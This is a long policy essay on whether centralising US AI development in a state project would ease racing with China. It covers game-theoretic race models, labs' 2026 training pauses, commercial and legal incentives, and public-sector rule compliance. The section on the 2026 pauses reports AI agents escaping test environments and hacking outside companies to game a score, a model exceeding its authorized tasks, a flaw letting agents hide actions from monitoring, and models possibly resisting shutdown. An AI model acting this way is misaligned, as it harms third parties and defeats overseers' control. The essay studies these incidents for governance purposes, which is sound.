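Merging the companies into one national project reduces the pressure to race even if it makes nobody faster, because it removes the closest competitor. If pooling their resources does speed up development and China doesn't respond, the pressure falls a great deal. But if China responds strongly enough, the merged project takes less care than the separate companies did.

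Armstrong and colleagues find that fewer teams usually means less danger, and they suggest encouraging groups to merge. The average effect can be modest, though. In their model, if each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1, all teams know each other's capabilities, and each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, then going from three teams to two reduces the chance of disaster from 75 percent to about 67 percent.

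Armstrong and colleagues also find, to their surprise, that information can be harmful. The danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. This is awkward for a state project, since governments have intelligence services to find out how far behind their rivals are, and Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special division to track adversaries' progress in AI. But two governments that know nothing about each other's projects can hardly check compliance with a treaty, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder trust.

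### What the formula misses

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model, including that teams know exactly how safe they are and make their final choices at once instead of reacting to each other over time. The model also leaves out the option of not building AI, as well as treaties, sabotage and war. It excludes the theft of AI models too, although a theft could erase a team's lead overnight.

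Another omission matters more for a national project. The leader in the model gains nothing by finishing early, so it spends its entire lead on safety. Real officials could use that lead to get new weapons sooner or to make sure they win by a wide margin. The formula therefore gives the most caution a leader can take without losing the race, and a government may take less.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to two states that choose between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions, which slows it down, but it can still finish first if it is far enough ahead. The paper also allows the harm from losing control to exceed the value of winning, which Armstrong and colleagues did not.

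Two states will both race if they are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than they fear a catastrophe, but both will pause if they fear a catastrophe enough. Between these extremes, there are conditions in which each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In other conditions, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the state behind it races because this is its only chance. A merger that increases the lead may therefore not bring safety, since everyone suffers if the state that is behind wins with an unsafe AI.

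This preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the boundaries between its cases depend on numbers that nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues' finding that a smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain is better supported, and it also appears in earlier models.

### A larger lead or a faster race

Hadshar and Davidson weigh both sides and conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would intensify racing between the United States and China and do little to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They think regulation could deal with most of the harmful competition between American companies, which leaves less for centralizing to fix. They lean against centralizing mainly because it would give too much power to a few people.

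They say they would change their minds if China lacked the computing power to respond, because the American lead would then actually grow, or if regulation of separate companies failed. They also put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, and a reader who thinks it much higher could reasonably care more about reducing the race at home. They describe the work as a rough research note and are more confident that the question is uncertain than that their own answer is right.

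They think that doing either arrangement well matters more than the choice between one project and several. They suggest, for example, that several companies could remain in business but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would provide a single authority that can order a stop, which is one of the main attractions of a merger, and the companies could still watch each other. It might also alarm China less.

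### Whether a state race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing using the assumptions of its supporters. These are that the first state with superintelligence would gain a military advantage large enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project could finish.

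They see only a few ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but that contradicts the assumption that states are well informed. The project might stay secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or China might believe it could win the race itself, in which case the race is close and America could lose. This is a serious problem for the idea of using a lead to work on safety. A lead big enough to allow a long pause gives China the strongest reason to attack, and the pause gives it time to do so.

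Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too quickly for other states to catch up, which is also when people would find AI hardest to control. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to the state that built it. Even if that state kept control, whoever commanded the AI would have more power at home than democratic institutions could check.

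On one view, states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to any race and will race only if it expects the other to. The usual argument for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If states are in a trust dilemma instead, reliable inspections could be enough to stop the race.

I would not say their case is watertight, a critic might object, and there are good grounds for the objection.

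Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over an activity that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They add that a government might still risk war if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A trust dilemma requires leaders who prefer restraint on both sides to winning alone, and leaders who felt sure they could control superintelligence might prefer to win.

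In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs step by step. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind. Then they lower the value of both sides racing, because it increases the risk of war and of losing control. They also lower the value of racing alone, because the winner might not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

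| Outcome for each side | Case for racing | Revised payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races and the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With these payoffs, a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back if its rival races. Racing is therefore never worse than holding back and is sometimes better.

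Their argument therefore depends on a further claim, that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. If the chance that China races is 20 percent when America holds back and 80 percent when America races, holding back is worth 2.4 to America on average and racing is worth 1.4. In general, holding back is better on these payoffs if racing would make the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race. If the rival has a two-in-three chance of racing even if America holds back, holding back can't be the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but the calculation shows that the case for holding back depends heavily on China's decision still being open.

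In mid-2025, there seemed to be little evidence that governments were racing to build AGI. They were spending relatively little on frontier AI, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. A national project would probably end all three, at least in America, and so give China stronger evidence of a race.

Racing also weakens the safety research that is supposed to make it acceptable. Much of this research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use to developers who can't stop. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

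### The case that a lead is still worth having

Supporters of racing can answer that restraint by one side may achieve little. If China is going to build superintelligence anyway, an America that holds back comes second and still faces most of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They call such certainty unrealistic, but a government may act on much less than certainty. Plan A warns that treaties may not last.

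On this view, a lead is the best protection available, which is why Aschenbrenner wanted a large one. Safety work done late in the race might be worth more than any amount done earlier, because researchers would then have powerful systems to study and to use as assistants. A country without a lead could not pause to do that work. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is exactly level with a hostile rival takes no precautions.

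This is a good argument that caution by one side requires a lead, but it doesn't show that a government with a lead would be cautious. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would care about safety, while the Trump administration has declared that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about alignment. He also assumed that China would neither attack first nor refuse America's terms afterwards. The lead could also be lost through theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies cannot at present stop a determined state from stealing their models. A state project would probably have better security, but it would also be a more tempting target.

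### Rules for stopping, and whether they would hold

If a lead is useful only to people willing to give some of it up by slowing down, a project needs rules that make them slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse sets out such rules in some detail. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could halt a training run at once by telling a designated colleague to stop it. This colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt would have to justify it in writing within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve each extension. A board would decide whether to resume. The President could also order an immediate halt.

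For slower dangers, she proposes checkpoints before and after a model's main training, before internal use, and whenever the model would get more access to systems or data. At each one, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that continuing is acceptably safe. The board could let them continue only by a supermajority vote. Since nobody yet knows how to make a full safety case for a much more advanced model, she concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

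The supermajority requirement means a divided board stops the project. The committee in *AI 2027* voted 6–4 to continue, which would have failed under a two-thirds rule. Hastings-Woodhouse models the appointment of the board's experts on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President nominates that board's five members and the Senate confirms them, with no more than three from one party. Unlike her proposed board, the nuclear board can only make recommendations, which the Department of Energy can reject.

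The rules for an emergency halt would probably work for a few hours, since stopping a training run is technically simple and costs little. Maintaining a pause for several months would be much harder. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, but she admits that the two can't be sharply separated and that worries about competitors could affect how much risk the members accept. When tests are inconclusive, she writes, fear of being overtaken may tempt the project to tolerate some chance of catastrophe. Without breaking any rule, officials could tell the board that China was two months behind and ask it to look at the safety case again. If the board still refused to end the pause, they could press Congress to change the law or wait for a seat to fall vacant. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a project that had become hugely powerful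 from ignoring its checks and balances, and they have not seen a plan that answers this convincingly.

The race model shows why the temptation would be strong, although Armstrong and colleagues do not apply it to binding rules. If their leader had a lead of 0.2, with enmity of 0.5 on both sides, and a law forced it to be completely safe, the rival would overtake it but would need to cut its own safety only to just under 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall from 60 percent to about 20 percent. The leader would be no worse off, because its expected payoff is 0.4 whether it runs the riskier project itself or the rival wins with the safer one.

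Enmity rises in a crisis. If each side comes to see the other's victory as no better than a disaster, the leader gets 0 from keeping the rule and 0.2 from breaking it. Breaking it would also raise the chance of disaster from about 20 percent to 80 percent.

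## Do commercial incentives hold AI companies back or push them on?

A company can go back on its own commitment to pause development. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a policy of pausing if its models became too capable for its safeguards, though the policy included an exception to account for less cautious rivals. It then replaced that commitment with published safety plans and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

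Competition is a more likely reason for Anthropic's new policy than pressure from Hegseth, who threatened the company on 24 February, the day the policy took effect. He wanted fewer limits on military use, which is a separate matter from when to pause, and Anthropic could hardly have rewritten the whole policy in a day.

One argument against nationalization is that a state project would escape the commercial pressures that keep private companies careful. This objection is serious only if those pressures are strong, and companies also face commercial pressure to hurry.

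### What could slow a company down

Fear of lawsuits should make a company test its products, because it may have to pay for the harm they do. This works less well as the possible harm grows, since a company can't lose more than it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue if an AI killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion could release a model early, with a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $15 billion. If waiting would remove the danger but cost $30 billion in sales, the public would want the company to wait, but its shareholders would not.

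Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he doesn't think liability is enough by itself. The blogger thezvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Insurers can make a client take precautions by charging more or refusing cover until it does. But Anthropic said in the prospectus for its share sale that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If no insurer will cover the worst outcomes, none can require precautions against them as a condition of cover.

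Customers can leave a company whose products are unreliable. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so it would notice if they left. But customers mostly care about harm to themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi blamed Anthropic's weak third quarter in 2026 on disappointing models, a strong competing product from OpenAI and worries about how long Anthropic kept customers' data. None of these is about an AI escaping human control. Some customers even want fewer restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that the Defense Department, after its dispute with Anthropic over military use, said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models.

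A reputation for safety can also help a company hire. The few people who know how to build frontier AI can choose between employers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did so, he says, those companies nearly always became more interested in those practices. He is describing his own company's success, and candidates may praise its safety work partly because they think it will get them hired. But the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require any customer to care about safety.

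Staff can also resign in public. Anderson Morris reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Investors might hold a company back if they thought a disaster would destroy it, but they also provide much of the money companies use to go faster.

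### What pushes a company on

More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company that released nothing for six months would therefore be trying to sell older models of the kind its customers usually abandon. Freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best private ones, and prices are falling fast. OpenAI cut its prices by 80 percent in July, and Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20 percent in September.

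Anthropic's revenue has still grown enormously, from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that the company was selling at a rate of $81 billion a year by the end of October.

By the end of September, Anthropic had agreed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is about eleven years of revenue at October's rate, although the company doesn't have to pay it all at once. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* notes that many of these payments are due even if demand disappoints, so a pause would reduce income while leaving those payments due. A short pause in training might cost less than this suggests, because the company could use the idle chips to serve customers.

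Fundraising adds to the pressure, since investors pay for training before anyone knows whether the model will sell. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. Thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

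### The pauses of 2026

AI companies nevertheless stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. The most serious incident came in July, when OpenAI's agents tried to raise their score on a hacking test by escaping their test environment and breaking into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also describes the pause.

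| Company | What slowed | How long | Immediate reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Training of models meant for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | Models had broken into three organizations during tests |
| Meta, by September | A Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns |
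| OpenAI, September | Training and much internal use of its best models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, autumn | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, with no new date given at the time | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks |
| Anthropic, November | Main training run for its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard for security and alignment |

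Anthropic gave its account of the summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters covered GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

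An incident or a bad test result explains most of these decisions, and in the clearest cases the company stopped only after its models had got out. Commercial worries may have contributed, because OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or take its business elsewhere. The government had also put pressure on the industry by forcing Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and delaying the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But no published order required the pauses in the table, and nobody outside the companies can say how much each concern mattered.

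OpenAI's 11-day pause in training shows how a company decides when to start again. OpenAI sent teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In an earlier review, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks after the restart, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the evaluators had not verified this.

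Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that an AI company can act cautiously without first having an incident. The company postponed the main training run for its next model until January. Amodei said that no security failure had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its security still wasn't good enough by then. It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, so the company's research was delayed by less than six weeks.

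Staff pressure may have contributed to the delay. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Axios reported shortly before Amodei announced the delay that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. The Axios report can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus in October, but the employees' concerns may well have begun before the report.

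Anthropic also had a good commercial reason to wait. It wanted the time partly to protect the model from theft, and a thief with a copy could use or sell Anthropic's most valuable product. Safety and profit both favored waiting, so it is hard to tell from this case what Anthropic would do if they conflicted.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay made much difference. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check the new one, and Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later. The article also describes a more consequential delay. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

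The lengths of these pauses make sense in a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead gives up half its lead by waiting six weeks. The pauses suggest that companies will give up part of a lead for safety, but none of them shows a company choosing to fall far behind.

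### Why a company might ask to be slowed down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement about the risk that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a later slowdown would need, but did not call for an immediate one.

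*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the document it covers. The experts Nolan cites say companies want a neutral, government-backed authority to check that a slowdown is happening and hold everyone to the same rules.

Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, because AI was speeding up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He proposed three steps:

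1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The other steps depend on rivals or governments. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work without making them give up commercial advantage.

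An invented example shows why a company might want this. Two companies are each deciding whether to delay a model by three months. If only one delays, it loses $4 billion in sales to the other. If both delay, each loses $1 billion because some customers spend less. Each company's delay also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $1.5 billion to each of them.

| Result for one company | Its rival delays | Its rival does not |
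|---|---|---|
| It delays | +$2 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| It does not delay | +$5.5 billion | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to delay is worth little even though both companies would gain if both delayed. If a regulator fined any company more than $3.5 billion for going ahead, each would do better by delaying, and both would have reason to support such a law.

A private agreement might achieve the same thing, but competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

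In November Amodei called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop the next one. It would also let the government block training or release. Anthropic began with its own 14-day wait, during which it can still use the new model for safety research. Amodei still rejects a complete halt because he thinks it is impractical, would give up large benefits and could let authoritarian states develop advanced AI first.

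Critics see a more selfish motive. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that it would create rules that large companies can afford to follow and start-ups can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slower race might also please investors, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last.

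A company can have these motives and still really fear disaster. But the motives affect which rules it will support, and a market leader has obvious reasons to prefer rules that keep it in the lead. Economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture, which he says usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while people are arguing intensely about AI regulation in public.

### What the share sale changes

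Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News describes as the largest public offering in history. A listed company has to tell investors about serious risks to its business and can be sued for misleading them. Anthropic's prospectus contains more than 90 pages of risks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company said that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down.

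The prospectus gives outsiders better evidence than an essay would, because Anthropic had to consider what it could safely say in a legal document about the delay to its next model. But disclosing a risk doesn't require a company to reduce it. Disclosure can even protect a company that takes the risk, since investors who were warned will find it harder to claim that the company deceived them.

Shareholders usually want growth. Anthropic told them that its safety measures could slow its progress against less careful competitors, but they can't force it to drop those measures. The founders hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company chooses most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against its stated mission. This might make some investors value the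 shares less, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

These arrangements protect the founders' freedom to race as much as their freedom to be cautious. thezvi thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Outside investors can still sell their shares, which would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' stakes. Despite the delay, the shares rose 16 percent on the day Amodei published his essay, but they also joined a major stock index that day, which forces some funds to buy them. A six-week delay that investors already knew about is a poor test of how they would react to a six-month one.

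OpenAI put off its own listing until 2027. It said it was waiting while it continued its safety work, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). The delay also lets it see how Anthropic's shares perform.

### Which brakes a state project would lose

A state project would largely lose the pressure from lawsuits, since a government can often refuse to let people sue it. It would not need private insurance or have shareholders to inform. If it served only government users, it would also lose the thousands of companies that now find faults in the products. Losing these pressures would matter most for ordinary failures, such as unreliable software or leaked data, where the damages are small enough for a company to pay and customers can see what went wrong. The same pressures do much less to prevent the catastrophes people usually have in mind when they discuss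 AGI.

State control would also remove several reasons to hurry, since a project funded by Congress could postpone a release without losing revenue. Fear of being overtaken would remain if China had its own project.

Pressure from staff is the restraint that a state project is most likely to keep, because it would need many of the same researchers and they could still resign. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees have already signed a letter urging their companies not to give in to military pressure for looser limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. But researchers at a secret project could not publish something like *Pacing the Frontier* without risking their security clearances. They would also have fewer other places to work if the government had closed the other companies' frontier projects.

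Reputation would matter to a state project too, with voters and Congress instead of customers, but only the failures they heard about would damage it. Hugging Face discovered the July break-in on its own and reported it to the police before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. A victim of a state project's agents might also notice an attack, but the government could classify the evidence of who was responsible.

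## Do governments obey the safety rules they set for companies?

People who can prove that a state project harmed them may still get nothing from a court. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the US government unless Congress has agreed. Congress generally agreed to such suits in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private person would be. But the Act has exceptions, and the most important one here bars claims based on an official's "discretionary function or duty", even if the official abused that discretion. The Act doesn't define the term, and courts have struggled to interpret it ever since.

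### The Nevada fallout case

Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear weapons program, exploded more than 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. Nearly 1,200 people later sued the government, blaming fallout for some 500 deaths and injuries. The trial judge heard 24 of their claims first, as a guide to the rest. In 1984, seventeen months after the thirteen-week trial, he found the government liable on nine claims and not liable on fourteen, and left one open.

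He accepted that the decision to test bombs was a matter of policy, so nobody could sue over it. But the safety and information officers at the site had not monitored the fallout fully or told people enough about it, and he thought the exception did not cover failures at that level.

The Supreme Court soon undermined this reasoning in a case about two aircraft that caught fire after federal officials had approved their designs. It held that what matters is whether a decision involved a judgement about policy, not the rank of the official who made it. The Tenth Circuit therefore overturned all nine awards in the fallout case, in *Allen v. United States* (1987). The plaintiffs could not point to any procedure in the Commission's plans that its staff had ignored, and complained instead that the plans were inadequate. The judges thought this was probably true, but drawing up the plans was a discretionary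 function, so it made no difference whether the Commission had been negligent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988, as the District of Nevada's *Roberts v. United States* (1989) records.

One of the three appeal judges reluctantly agreed with the result. He noted the trial court's finding that officials had decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern". In his view, the Act had become a false promise except for minor car accidents and perhaps some medical malpractice. This is close to the opposite of what a dangerous technology needs, because the government could pay for a far larger disaster than any company could, but the law excuses it from liability for many of the worst mistakes it could make.

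The ruling also gives officials a reason to keep their safety rules vague. If they have only a general duty to protect the public, courts will not review how they carry it out. If they write down a specific procedure and their staff ignore it, they can lose that immunity from review. Hastings-Woodhouse's rules for halting a state AI project might be specific enough to make the government liable for breaking them. But the victims would first have to find out about the breach, and the records would probably be secret.

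The government does not always escape liability. In the Ninth Circuit's *Prescott v. United States* (1992), which concerned 220 people who had worked at the Nevada site, it claimed immunity for everything it did in running the tests. The judges disagreed and required it to prove, for each alleged failure, that its staff had a choice and that the choice rested on social, economic or political policy. The workers could continue their case, but they were not guaranteed to win. According to ELR's *McKay v. United States* (1983), a legal digest entry, an appeals court ruled a year before the Supreme Court's decision on the aircraft that the government and two contractors could be liable for radioactive contamination of land near the Rocky Flats nuclear facility. Congress can also pay people whom the courts turn away, and in 1990 it set up a compensation scheme for some of those who had lived downwind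 of the Nevada tests.

### Soldiers and contractors

The Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service. If a state project gave its systems to the military first, the people most likely to discover the faults would have the weakest claim to compensation.

A state project would probably rely on contractors, as the nuclear program did. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over that program, its workforce included about 6,000 soldiers and government employees and 38,000 contractor employees. Some people who took part in atmospheric nuclear tests later sued the contractors, including the University of California, to get around the government's immunity. In 1984 Congress turned any such lawsuit into one against the government, even if the injury had happened decades earlier, which let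 the government rely on its own exceptions to liability. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law and rejected the participants' claims in *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (1987).

Suppliers of military equipment have a more general defence, established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned because he could not open the escape hatch under water. The Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. An AI company might struggle to use this defence, because nobody can specify a model's behaviour as precisely as the design of a hatch, but it would still have a good reason to report the dangers it knew about.

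A company that doubted the defence could ask for indemnity, a promise that the government will pay any damages. The government covered the nuclear test contractors' liability and legal costs, and Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows defence agencies to make similar promises for unusually hazardous work. Indemnity is better for victims than immunity because the government pays them, but it weakens the company's financial reason to be careful just as much.

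### Do public bodies break the rules more often?

None of this would matter much if public bodies followed safety rules without the threat of a lawsuit. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) compared public and private operators doing the same work under the same American laws. They used official records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and 89 percent of the water utilities. The researchers controlled for other differences, such as facility size, the previous year's record and county poverty.

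| Outcome | Public operators compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious clean air violations | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test or report on water | 29% more | Yes |
| Fine for breaking clean air rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Any punishment for breaking clean air rules | 1% less likely | No |
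| Formal action over drinking water | 3% less likely | No |

The differences in air pollution are small in absolute terms. Public ownership raised a facility's chance of breaking the rules in a given year by about one percentage point. The evidence on punishment is weaker, because only the difference in fines is clear.

Konisky and Teodoro suggest that public bodies find the rules harder to obey than private companies do, and have less to lose by breaking them. A private company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public agency has to persuade politicians to raise prices or find the money elsewhere. A fine on a public body comes out of public funds, and a regulator can hardly close a town's only water supplier. Public bodies also have political allies who can change the rules for them. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series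 of court cases over the environmental effects of a dam, and then Congress exempted the dam.

A state AGI project could try the same thing. Suppose Congress made every developer observe the waiting period that Amodei has proposed for new models. A state project's leaders could tell Congress that China was catching up and ask for an exemption. If Congress agreed, the rule would delay internal use at companies but not at the state project.

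The study is a limited guide to such a project. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large facility under the Clean Air Act, public ones still had more violations, but the difference could have been due to chance. Most of the public bodies were local, and only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal. The one earlier comparison they found, a 2008 study of water systems by Wallsten and Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

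Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government* reaches a similar conclusion about water pollution: public bodies are more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act, though it also reports that poor data make the two sectors hard to compare. Public bodies can still be careful. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s and says it has never had a reactor accident. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) quotes Konisky as saying that privatization is not the only solution, and that stronger incentives or more help might also get public agencies to comply.

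### What the nuclear plant study compares

A study of American nuclear plants also favours operators under commercial pressure, though it did not test state ownership. From the late 1990s, price-regulated electricity utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that charged market prices for power. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept.

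The comparison is therefore between two ways of earning money. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) writes that a regulated monopoly may earn its profit on the capital it has invested, however well or badly it runs the plant. He says the unsold plants in a related study of output belonged to regulated private utilities or government-owned ones, so the group that did worse included both private and government-owned plants.

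Fires, unplanned changes in power, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the plants with new owners, relative to the other plants. Output rose at the same time. In a London School of Economics blog post, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners took more care because they would lose a great deal of profit in a shutdown, while a utility with regulated prices would lose less.

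The improvement may be smaller than it looked. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research. They found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Neither study found much evidence that the sales made reactors more dangerous, but it is now less certain that the sales made them safer.

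If Hausman's explanation is right, a state AGI project with no customers would have less reason to prevent the minor failures that interrupt a service, though its managers might still worry about losing time to China. But the study can't measure the risk of a disaster directly, and Hausman warns that her result depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant.

### A project that inspects itself

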